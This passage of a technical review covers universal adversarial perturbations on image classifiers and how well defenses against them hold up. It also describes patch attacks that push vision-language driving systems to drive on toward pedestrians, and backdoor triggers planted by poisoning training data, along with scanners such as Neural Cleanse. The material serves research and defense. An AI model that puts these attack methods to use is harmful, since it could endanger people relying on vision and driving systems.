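The figures for the two VGG networks suggest that similar architecture helps transfer. Zhang and colleagues also found these two networks the most alike when they compared networks by the correlation of their logits. The correlation was 0.48 and 0.55 between the two VGG networks and at most 0.36 for any other pair. Among the other pairs, it predicts little about transfer. ResNet-152 to VGG-16 and VGG-16 to AlexNet both have a correlation of 0.36, but their targeted fooling rates are 1.63% and 0.03%.

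Park and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate architecture from learned features. In the first, they took the dataset in which only a universal perturbation indicates each image's label, this time under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They froze the features of a trained network, fitted a linear classifier on them using this dataset, and tested it on ordinary images. A high score means the network's features respond to the perturbation somewhat as they do to real members of the target class.

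| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 36.9% |
| ResNet-18, different random start | 35.0% |
| VGG-16 | 26.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 22.3% |

A different random start lowers the fooling rate by only two points, so two networks with the same design and training respond to the pattern in nearly the same way. A different architecture lowers it by about ten points. Adversarial training lowers it even more, although the architecture is unchanged.

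The second experiment supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues computed a perturbation for "bird" on an ordinary ResNet-18 and multiplied it by increasing factors. A second ordinary network labelled more and more images "bird" as the pattern grew stronger, but an adversarially trained ResNet-18 did not, at any strength they tried. A perturbation computed on the adversarially trained network, with an ℓ2 norm of 30 instead of 6, did fool the ordinary network, even when they scaled it down. Sharing an architecture is therefore not enough for transfer. The cues a network has learned to use matter at least as much, and the ordinary network seems to use both faint cues and the more conspicuous ones that the robust network uses.

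### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

If transfer depends on shared features and similar architecture, it should weaken between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Lee and colleagues tested this with PSP-UAP on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT3, a transformer. The ℓ∞ budget is again 10/255, and any change of label counts as a success. The last column averages the rates on AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

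| Computed on | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

ConvNeXt-B's perturbation changes more than half of the labels on the older convolutional networks but only 13.9% on DeiT3. DeiT3's perturbation (second row) hardly affects DeiT3, even though the attack had that model's weights. It still changes 43.1% of labels on networks it was not built on. The attack found a pattern that disturbs convolutional networks in general, so this result is better evidence that the older networks are fragile than that they share anything with the transformer.

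Lee and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations inherently transfer poorly to transformers, whether or not the attacker has training images. Their test is too narrow to support this, because it uses only data-free attacks and one transformer, DeiT3. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for a perturbation on GoogLeNet, and it lowered the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 by 23 points. The two results can't be compared directly, because the genetic algorithm limits the perturbation's overall norm instead of the change to each pixel value, and the study counts correct labels instead of changed ones. The drop in ViT-B/16's accuracy still shows that some perturbations transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. DeiT3's resistance may be partly due to how it was trained, as Cools and colleagues found for patches.

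### Driving models that share image encoders

Newer systems often join an image encoder to a language model so they can describe a scene and recommend an action in words. Many reuse an encoder from the CLIP family, which learned to match photographs with their captions. An attack on a common encoder might therefore transfer to every system that uses it.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language driving systems in a simulator. Dolphins uses a CLIP encoder, OmniDrive uses a related encoder called EVA-02, and LeapVAD uses the vision-language model Qwen-VL. The attack is a visible patch on a bus shelter or billboard, with no limit on its norm. It is universal only in the sense that the same patch must work in every frame as the car approaches. At the crosswalk, the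 patch is meant to make the system recommend driving on while a pedestrian is crossing. The table gives the share of frames in which it did.

| Patch optimised on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Transfer is far higher than in the sea lion experiment, even though the criterion is targeted. A driving system chooses among a handful of actions instead of 1,000 labels, and the patch is large and conspicuous. Results on a simulated highway, where the patch is meant to make the car turn right toward a barrier, are all 1.3 to 3.4 points higher.

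Fernandez and colleagues report average transfer rates of 0.815 for the crosswalk and 0.833 for the highway. They define the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on the other model divided by its success rate on the model it came from. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, they print 0.85, while the formula gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. They seem to have divided by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead, and the highway table has the same error. Applying the formula throughout raises the averages to 0.84 and 0.85.

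The correction also raises OmniDrive's average incoming rate, for patches from other models, from 0.81, the lowest of the three, to 0.89, the highest. Fernandez and colleagues had credited the low rate to OmniDrive's different encoder, which they said partly isolates it. They also attribute the strong transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD to CLIP-based encoders in both, although they list LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL, and the corrected rates between OmniDrive and LeapVAD are on average at least as high as those between Dolphins and LeapVAD. Each rate comes from five runs of 8 to 12 frames, so one frame changes it by about two percentage points and small differences mean little. The experiment therefore supports transfer between the three systems, but not the claim that shared encoders explain it.

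The researchers optimised a fourth patch on all three models together. It succeeded in 64.3% of frames on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. The patch optimised on LeapVAD alone did better on all three, so optimising for several models brought no advantage here. The comparison runs had no patch, so it is unclear how often an ordinary poster of the same size would mislead these systems.

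## Robustness to universal perturbations and how defenses are tested

The fooling rates in the earlier sections measure how well particular attacks worked against particular networks. Someone defending a network needs to know how much damage the worst perturbation within the budget could do, even if nobody has computed it yet.

### One perturbation for all inputs or one for each

Let L(x, y) be the training loss, which is high when the network gives the image x a label other than the correct one, y. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, define the universal adversarial risk as the highest average loss that a single vector can cause:

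ρ_uni = max_{‖v‖_p ≤ ξ} E[ L(x + v, y) ]

An attacker who can compute a new perturbation v_x for every image causes the adversarial risk:

ρ_adv = E[ max_{‖v_x‖_p ≤ ξ} L(x + v_x, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The formulas differ only in whether the attacker chooses the perturbation before or after seeing the image.

The universal risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk. Let v* be the single vector that causes the highest average loss. An attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each image can still use v* on all of them, so the worst loss on each image is at least L(x + v*, y). Averaging over images gives ρ_adv ≥ ρ_uni, with equality only if v* is a worst choice for almost every image. The universal risk is also at least as high as the average clean loss, because the zero vector is within every budget.

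ρ_adv can be much larger than ρ_uni. Suppose the linear classifier has two equally common labels and classifies every clean image correctly, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With a large enough budget, the per-image attacker can get every image mislabelled, so ρ_adv = 1. A single vector can change labels in only one class, so ρ_uni = 1/2.

Any method that limits the damage from per-image attacks therefore also limits the damage from universal attacks with the same budget. Likewise, if a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within ξ changes an image's label, no universal perturbation within ξ can change it either. But per-image certificates are of little help at the budgets that universal attacks use. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports that no ImageNet network could resist per-image attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. A useful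 guarantee at that size would have to rely on the attacker being limited to the same v for every image.

Nobody can compute exactly the most damage a universal perturbation can do to a deep network, so researchers run an attack and report the damage it does, which is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Low damage may mean that the defense works or that the attack was weak. An attack is often weak because researchers computed it for the network before they added the defense. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because researchers compute it for the defended network, with full knowledge of the defense.

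### Ten fixed perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested training on perturbed images as a defense. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more epochs, or passes through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, chosen at random. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

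The iterative algorithm, run again on the fine-tuned network, found a new perturbation with a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. Repeating the whole procedure, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, gave a rate of 80.0%. Further rounds generally did not lower the rate below 76.2%. The error on clean images rose slightly.

The result looks modest because the test was adaptive. If the researchers had tested the network only on the ten perturbations it had trained on, they might have reported a success.

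Training on a fixed pool of ten universal perturbations fails because a network has far more than ten, often nearly perpendicular to one another. The network can learn to resist those ten and remain sensitive to the rest. Mummadi and colleagues likewise suspect that the model overfits to a fixed set of perturbations during training.

Training against a fixed pool of perturbations can be improved by adding new ones as the classifier changes. Perolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treat the defense as a game in which each player responds to the opponent's past moves. The attacker computes a new universal perturbation for the current classifier, and the classifier trains against perturbations chosen at random from all those computed so far.

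Mummadi and colleagues compared both kinds of pool with adversarial training, which computes new perturbations for every batch, on a small residual network for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave more robustness than either pool at the same clean accuracy. It also took only 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 for repeated fixed pools and 3,840 for the growing pool, because each perturbation in a pool requires a full run of the iterative algorithm.

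### Updating the perturbation with the weights

Shafahi and colleagues put the universal risk directly into training. If w stands for the network's weights, the goal is

min_w max_{‖v‖_p ≤ ξ} (1/N) Σ_i L(w, x_i + v, y_i)

Solving the inner problem from scratch for every update of the weights would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one perturbation throughout training and improve it a little at a time. For each batch of images, the method does the following:

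1. Update the weights w to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss with respect to v.
3. Set v ← v + ξ·sign(g), then clip every entry to the range [−ξ, ξ].

Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a perturbation updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights. It seems able to, since each step moves every entry by the full budget. An entry at +ξ can therefore reach −ξ within two batches. If v starts at zero, its entries are always −ξ, 0 or +ξ. The drawback is that v mainly reflects the last few batches, so Shafahi and colleagues call it "mini-batch universal".

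The procedure takes twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for w and v in the same pass and adds almost no training time.

To test the defended networks, Shafahi and colleagues recomputed a universal perturbation for each one, using gradient steps on a capped loss. This attack is stronger than the iterative algorithm. After the same ten passes through 5,000 ImageNet images, it lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9% to 22.5%, while the iterative algorithm lowered it to 36.0%.

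The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The per-image attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and projects the perturbation back into the budget after each one.

| Training | Clean images | Recomputed universal attack | Per-image attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image adversarial, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
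| Per-image adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal adversarial, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

Ordinary seven-step adversarial training at the same perturbation budget already protects well against universal attacks. They lower that network's accuracy by about one point, and the universally trained network's by less than two. The main advantage of universal training is that it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points instead of 8. It also takes about a quarter of the time, but it gives much less resistance to per-image attacks.

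On ImageNet, clean accuracy drops more. With a budget of 10, universal training of AlexNet raised accuracy under the recomputed attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that uses less computation reached only 28.3% under attack, with 48.4% on clean images.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101, which kept 74.43% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.23% for the ordinary network. That is surprisingly high, only 2.4 points below the 76.8% they report for an ordinary, deeper ResNet-152 on clean images. They don't give the robust ResNet-101's clean accuracy. Given AlexNet's loss of seven points, the ResNet-101 result needs a fuller account before it can count as strong evidence.

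### Sharing a perturbation within a batch

Mummadi and colleagues take a position between per-image and universal training. They split each batch of d images into groups of s, which they call heaps, and compute one perturbation for each heap with a few gradient steps. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. A larger s brings the training problem closer to the universal one:

ρ_adv = ρ_heap(1) ≥ ρ_heap(2) ≥ ρ_heap(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ_heap(d) ≥ ρ_uni

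Each inequality has the same proof as before. If two heaps merge into one, the attacker has to use one perturbation instead of two. The attacker could have achieved the same result before the merge by using that perturbation on both smaller heaps. The computation takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training, because both need one gradient per image at each step.

The images in a heap share one limited perturbation, so using it to raise the loss on one image can leave less of it for the others. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each image, as the small-batch attacks do. The cap is −log 0.2, so the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

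They measured robustness as the size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that makes the network mislabel at least 75% of test images. They recomputed it for every defended network, using binary search to find the smallest size. A better search could find a smaller perturbation, so the last column below gives upper limits on robustness. Both kinds of training use a training budget of 10 and put most or all of the weight on perturbed images.

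| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.4% | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, shared adversarial (s = 64) | 90.9% | 36.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, ordinary training | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, adversarial | 63.5% | 27.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, shared adversarial (s = 32) | 72.7% | 25.6 |

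At the same training budget, ordinary adversarial training gives more universal robustness than shared training but loses roughly three to five times as much accuracy. To separate the two effects, Mummadi and colleagues trained with many budgets and compared networks of similar accuracy. At about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the smallest universal perturbation that fooled the network had a size of 44.1 for shared training and 38.1 for ordinary adversarial training. At about 72% accuracy on ImageNet, the sizes were 25.6 and 23.9.

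Shared training loses its advantage when accuracy on ImageNet stays nearly intact. Ordinary adversarial training with a small budget reached 20.2 at 74.8% accuracy, and shared training showed the same trade-off, with 19.7 at 75.2% and 21.4 at 73.9%.

Differences of a few units are also within measurement noise. In one ImageNet series, adversarial training with a budget of 10 gave lower robustness (13.9) than training with a budget of 2 (17.9). The ImageNet search used 20 gradient steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. The main result is too large to be explained by this noise. A universal perturbation has to be about three times as large to fool the shared-trained network as to fool the original, and at that size it is clearly visible. Shared training lowered accuracy by five points.

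Adversarial training also weakens dominant labels. Under an untargeted universal attack, the undefended ImageNet network gave nearly every image the same wrong label. The networks trained with ordinary or shared adversarial training spread their predictions over many more labels.

Shared training protects less well than ordinary adversarial training against per-image attacks. Mummadi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with an attacker trying to make it output one fixed, false scene. At similar clean performance, a universal perturbation needed a size of up to 111.7 after shared training and 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training. A per-image perturbation needed a size of 5.9 after shared training and 11 after ordinary training.

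One proposed explanation is that a per-image perturbation can both add false structure and erase real structure, such as the edge of a window. A universal perturbation can't reliably erase anything, because the attacker doesn't know what the image will contain. Shared training therefore teaches the network mostly to resist added patterns.

### Cleaning the image or the features

Retraining a large network may be impractical, so some defenses correct its inputs instead. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) put a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of the classifier to turn each image into a corrected image of the same size. They train it on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier's prediction for the corrected image matches its prediction for the clean one, while keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

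Every image first goes through the rectifier, and a separate detector then determines whether the image classifier receives the corrected version or the original. The detector takes the difference between the two, which should contain any perturbation, and breaks it down into frequencies. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, then labels the image as clean or perturbed. The image classifier receives the corrected version only if the label is perturbed. Using the corrected version of clean images can reduce accuracy by 1 to 2%.

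For each network and norm, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 universal perturbations with the iterative algorithm, trained the rectifier on 20 of them and tested it on the other five. To give the rectifier more variety in training, they combined the 20 into synthetic perturbations until they had 250. Half of the test images were perturbed.

With ℓ∞ perturbations of size 10, the detector was right about 98% of the time on all three networks. Overall accuracy, on images that the unprotected network labelled correctly when clean, was 93.7% for GoogLeNet, 92.5% for CaffeNet and 87.9% for VGG-F. Half of the test images were clean, so even if all of those were labelled correctly, accuracy on the perturbed half must have been at least 87%, 85% and 76% respectively. This is a substantial recovery, since the original perturbations fooled each network on at least 80% of images.

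The defense generalises less well to other kinds of perturbation. When Akhtar and colleagues trained GoogLeNet's detector on ℓ2 perturbations and tested it on ℓ∞ ones, its accuracy fell to 81.3%. They attribute the drop to GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations having a smaller ℓ2 norm than those for the other two networks, about 2,400 compared with 2,850.

All the test perturbations came from the unprotected classifier, so none of these numbers measures an adaptive attack. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker could compute a stronger perturbation through the rectifier and classifier together, since gradients pass through both, and they recommend keeping the rectifier and detector secret. They add that stronger perturbations are easier to detect. The GoogLeNet result gives this some support, but it also suggests that an informed attacker would look for a perturbation that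 fools the classifier with a smaller ℓ2 norm. Shafahi and colleagues note that informed attackers easily defeated similar input-cleaning defenses against per-image perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues raise the same objection to a detector by Ruan and Dai, which uses extra "shadow" classifiers to reject perturbed images.

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, make the correction inside the network. A convolutional filter with weights W computes weighted sums of its input, so a perturbation r can change any output of the filter by at most

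‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖_p

where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the weights add up to 3 in absolute value, a perturbation of 10 per input number changes an output by at most 30. Filters with large weights can therefore pass on the most noise, and Borkar and colleagues rank the filters by this sum.

To test whether the ranking identifies the filters that matter, they removed the noise from the top-ranked half of the first-layer filters and left it in the rest. Accuracy on 1,000 perturbed images rose from 10% to 56% for CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% for GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% for VGG-16, all within two points of the clean accuracy. This experiment requires the clean activations, which a real defense doesn't have. The actual defense inserts small trainable units in up to six layers to reconstruct the activations of the vulnerable filters, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

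Borkar and colleagues report that their method restores over ten points more accuracy than earlier defenses and protects against types of universal attack that the units did not train on. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) tested the method against targeted attacks as part of their own comparison. It cut the targeted fooling rate to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, but accuracy on perturbed images was only 46.8%. The attacker rarely got the chosen label, yet the network was still wrong on more than half of the perturbed images. These results don't show how well the method would resist an attack computed through the inserted units, which are ordinary layers with gradients.

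Two related methods limit the overall size of the feature vectors, because adversarial patches tend to produce very large ones. In the same comparison, targeted fooling rates with these methods were still 55.9% and 62.3%. Small perturbations spread over the whole image can apparently fool a classifier without producing unusually large features.

### Training without a universal attack

Some methods try to remove the network's sensitivity without computing universal perturbations. Jacobian regularization uses the singular-vector attack's approximation that a small perturbation v changes the network's scores by about J(x)v. The size of this change is at most ‖J(x)‖_F · ‖v‖₂, where ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Adding a penalty on ‖J(x)‖_F² to the training loss therefore limits how far any small perturbation can move the scores.

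A small Jacobian doesn't by itself make a network robust. Dividing all the logits by ten makes the Jacobian ten times smaller without changing any predicted labels, so the bound has to be compared with the margin between the top scores. The linear approximation also holds only near x, and on ImageNet a universal perturbation is dozens of times as long as the distance from x to the decision boundary. A low Jacobian penalty therefore can't replace testing with an adaptive attack.

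Sun and colleagues start from the dominance of the perturbation's features over the photograph's. They turn the activations a_k of a layer into numbers that add up to one, and compute their entropy:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j),  H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is high when many neurons have similar activations and low when a few dominate. The last pooling layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 outputs, so its maximum entropy is log 2048, or about 7.6. In that layer, entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and about 5.6 for images with a universal perturbation. The difference was small in the early layers and grew with depth.

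Democratic Training defends a network by fine-tuning it on clean images and altered copies of them. To make each copy, it takes gradient steps within a budget of 10/255 to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then trains the network to give both versions the correct label. Because it computes the changes separately for each image, the method amounts to per-image adversarial training with a different attack objective. It needs at most 5% of the training images and no target label.

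On seven convolutional networks, Democratic Training reduced the average targeted fooling rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%, while lowering clean accuracy by about two points. The repair took 19 minutes on average. These figures apply to perturbations computed before the repair. Sun and colleagues also recomputed the attack on six of the repaired networks in an appendix, using the small-batch gradient method with the same targets.

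| Network and data | Before repair | After repair, old perturbation | After repair, recomputed perturbation | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, recomputed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 71% | 48.0% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% | 66% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 66% | 49.1% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% | 97% | 65.5% |
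| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% | 84% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 88% | 55.9% |

The second to fourth columns are targeted fooling rates. Recomputing the attack raises the average rate on the repaired networks from 2.6% to 23.6%, and the average accuracy is 48.6%, compared with about 79% on clean images. Sun and colleagues describe the remaining success as very low, which fits GoogLeNet's 5.8% but not ShuffleNet's 40.9%. The repair still makes attacks much harder. The rates are lower limits on what an attacker can achieve, since a different recomputed attack on ResNet-50 reached 16.5% instead of 11.5%.

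Sun and colleagues also test an attacker who knows about the entropy and adds a term to keep it high. On the repaired ResNet-50, this attack's success rate was at most 0.1% in every setting. One setting gives the extra term zero weight, which leaves the plain attack, and the success rate there was also 0.1%. But the plain attack reached 11.5% when recomputed on the repaired network. The attacker evidently computed the perturbations in this test on the original network, so the test isn't adaptive.

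On the original network, with the extra term at half weight, perturbed images had an entropy of 7.07, almost the same as clean images, and the targeted fooling rate was still 75.9%. So low entropy often accompanies universal perturbations but isn't necessary for them, and a detector based on low entropy would miss these perturbations.

Sun and colleagues found that adversarial training performed worse than their own method. Untargeted adversarial fine-tuning left a targeted fooling rate of 45.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points. This seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network lost only about one point of accuracy to a universal attack. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned with the same small set of images that their own method uses, while Shafahi and colleagues trained at length on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The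 comparison by Sun and colleagues is informative for someone who has received a finished network and a few thousand images, but it doesn't show how well adversarial training works in general.

Two stronger defenses in the comparison are TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and DensePure, which repeatedly removes noise from the image and takes a majority vote. TRADES left a targeted fooling rate of 2.2% and an accuracy of 81.6% on perturbed images, and DensePure 1.0% and 80.2%. They lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 and 12.1 points. Sun and colleagues present these figures as averages over six networks, but the networks' average clean accuracy after the loss would be about 70%, which is lower than the reported accuracy on perturbed images. The figures fit only their CIFAR-10 network, which started with 93% clean accuracy. On that network, Democratic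 Training reached 86.0% on the old perturbations and lost three points of clean accuracy, so it still did better, but by less than the averages suggest. The appendix reports no recomputed attack for this network, and Sun and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work.

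## Universal perturbations and backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that causes a chosen output because someone tampered with the model's training data or weights. A face-recognition network with a backdoor might name the same person for every photograph that has a small white square in one corner. The network recognises faces normally when the square is absent, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Triggers and universal perturbations are both fixed patterns that redirect most inputs, but a universal perturbation works without any tampering.

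Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. They stamped a white square covering about 1% of the image on 10 to 20% of the training images, changed the labels of those images to a target label, and trained as usual. They did this for one network that reads digits, one that recognises traffic signs and two that recognise faces. They also studied two face-recognition networks from an earlier project, the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons.

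### The two side by side

The table compares these backdoors with the universal perturbations from earlier sections. The success rate for universal perturbations is that of the targeted perturbations of Zhang and colleagues.

| | Universal perturbation | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attacker searches an untampered network for a pattern | The attacker teaches the network a pattern |
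| Size | At most 10 out of 255 per number, over the whole image | A solid patch over 1 to 7% of the image |
| Images sent to the chosen label | 50 to 83% | 97 to 99.9% |
| Accuracy on clean images | Unchanged | 0.3 to 2.6 points lower |
| Removal | Train the network against perturbations recomputed as it changes | Break the link between the trigger and the label |

The success rates come from different tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. It is in the expected direction, because the designer of a backdoor can choose almost any pattern and train the network to respond to it, while the designer of a universal perturbation has to find a pattern the network already responds to.

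Cause is a better way to tell universal perturbations and backdoor triggers apart than visibility or clean accuracy. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) also distinguishes patterns that work because of deliberate mistraining from patterns that work without it. Visibility is unreliable because designers of either kind of attack can make their patterns conspicuous or faint. *CUBA* (2025), which proposes a new backdoor attack, lists visibility as a weakness of universal perturbations and imperceptible triggers as a strength of backdoors, but in the table the triggers are white squares and the universal perturbations are faint. Clean accuracy doesn't help much either, since a loss of 0.3 points is easy to miss and the owner of a tampered network rarely has an untampered copy to compare it with.

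### Reconstructing a trigger

Someone who downloads a network has its weights but usually no record of its training. Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. It describes a trigger by a pattern Δ, an array of colours the size of the image, and a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0 the photograph stays as it was. The method then takes three steps:

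1. For a label t, find the mask and pattern that minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁ over a set of clean images. The first term is low when the network gives the stamped images the label t, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Check whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the others.

Step 1 is a targeted universal attack that penalizes the size of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues adjust the penalty weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images are classified as the target label t, then compare how much of the picture has to change for each label. If a backdoor leads to t, the change needed for t can't be larger than the planted trigger, which its designer will have kept small.

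The test in step 3 uses the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose the smallest masks for ten labels have sizes 10, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55. The median is 50.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives about 3.7. The first label's mask is 40.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 40.5/3.7, or about 11. The method flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

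All six tampered networks had an index above 3, and their untampered counterparts were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 untouched labels in one tampered face-recognition network, which has 1,283 labels, and one in another such network. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,283 labels would fall below the threshold by chance, so the false flags are unsurprising. Wang and colleagues regard them as useful warnings about labels that are easier to reach than the rest.

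The reconstructed trigger usually differs from the planted one. For the poisoned networks it appeared in the right corner but was often smaller, with a mask size of 171 instead of 576 in one case. For the two Trojan Attack networks it differed in position and appearance and was 6 to 11 times smaller. The reconstructed trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of images. A backdoored network therefore responds to patterns that the attacker never planted, presumably because it learns something less specific than the exact trigger.

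This complicates removal. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), explains that an owner can retrain the network to unlearn a reconstructed trigger, but that this works much less well when the reconstruction differs from the original. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that a useful trigger must survive compression and resizing. If so, the network must also respond to many patterns close to the trigger, and unlearning one of them need not disable the others.

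### Why a clean network can look backdoored

The anomaly index compares labels only with one another, so one label that is unusually easy to reach can make the method report a backdoor in a clean network. Suppose nobody tampered with the ten-label network above, and its easiest label needs a mask of 30 instead of 10. That label's index is then 20.5/3.7, or about 5.5, which is high enough for the method to report a backdoor. "Common iguana" is an unusually easy label on the ordinary VGG-19 that Ye and colleagues attacked with a faint pattern.

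That pattern would probably not lead Neural Cleanse to flag the network, however, because the method measures size by adding up the mask values. Changing a pixel by 10 out of 255 takes a mask value of at least 10/255. Over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the total is about 1,970, more than three times that of a solid 24 by 24 square (576). Penalising this sum favours compact patches, so the method is likely to mistake a clean network for a backdoored one only if a compact patch can also send most inputs to some label.

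The same preference can make reconstruction miss a planted trigger that is faint and covers the whole image, because such a trigger is large by this measure. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that reconstruction methods which limit a trigger's size in the input fail on triggers such as a change in the picture's style.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

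Easy patches are common in clean networks. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for counterparts of 20 published backdoor attacks. They call these counterparts natural backdoors. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made an untampered VGG-16 assign one label to 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images. The planted trigger they compared it with covered about 48 by 48 pixels, nearly five times the area.

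They also tested 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, trying five or six target labels on each and reporting the best result. Patches no larger than a typical planted trigger reached success rates between 76% and 96%, averaging 88%. One kind of planted trigger, a slight warping of the image, had no effective natural counterpart. The best natural versions averaged only 31.5%, which Tao and colleagues attribute to such distortions not occurring in real photographs.

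They count 315 natural backdoors in the 56 models, using a generous definition that accepts any pattern no larger than the corresponding planted trigger. For one family of attacks, this lets the pattern replace up to 20% of each pixel's value, a change of as much as 51 out of 255. Another family replaces half the picture with part of an image from a different class and succeeds 99.95% of the time. They find this unsurprising, and it is hard to call it a hidden weakness.

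Three existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, found 24, 53 and 65 of these patterns. Tao and colleagues present the low numbers as a shortcoming, which they are for someone who wants to find every exploitable pattern. But someone who only wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model would prefer that the scanner found none, because each one could lead to a false accusation.

Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations, which they say are added to the input, must be imperceptible, and have no chosen label. But only the original 2016 attack lacks a chosen label, since later attacks choose one, and adversarial patches had already dropped the requirement of imperceptibility. A natural patch backdoor is the same thing as a universal adversarial patch found in a clean network. Their category of natural backdoors is wider, though, because it also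 includes transformations that no fixed vector can express, such as a change of style.

They trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed patterns jointly on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on others trained on the same images. Most of the patterns succeeded on more than 70% of images, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one network. But every network tested was convolutional and trained on the same data. Trying the patterns on a network of the same design trained on other images would have better tested the dataset's contribution.

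### Scanners built on universal perturbations

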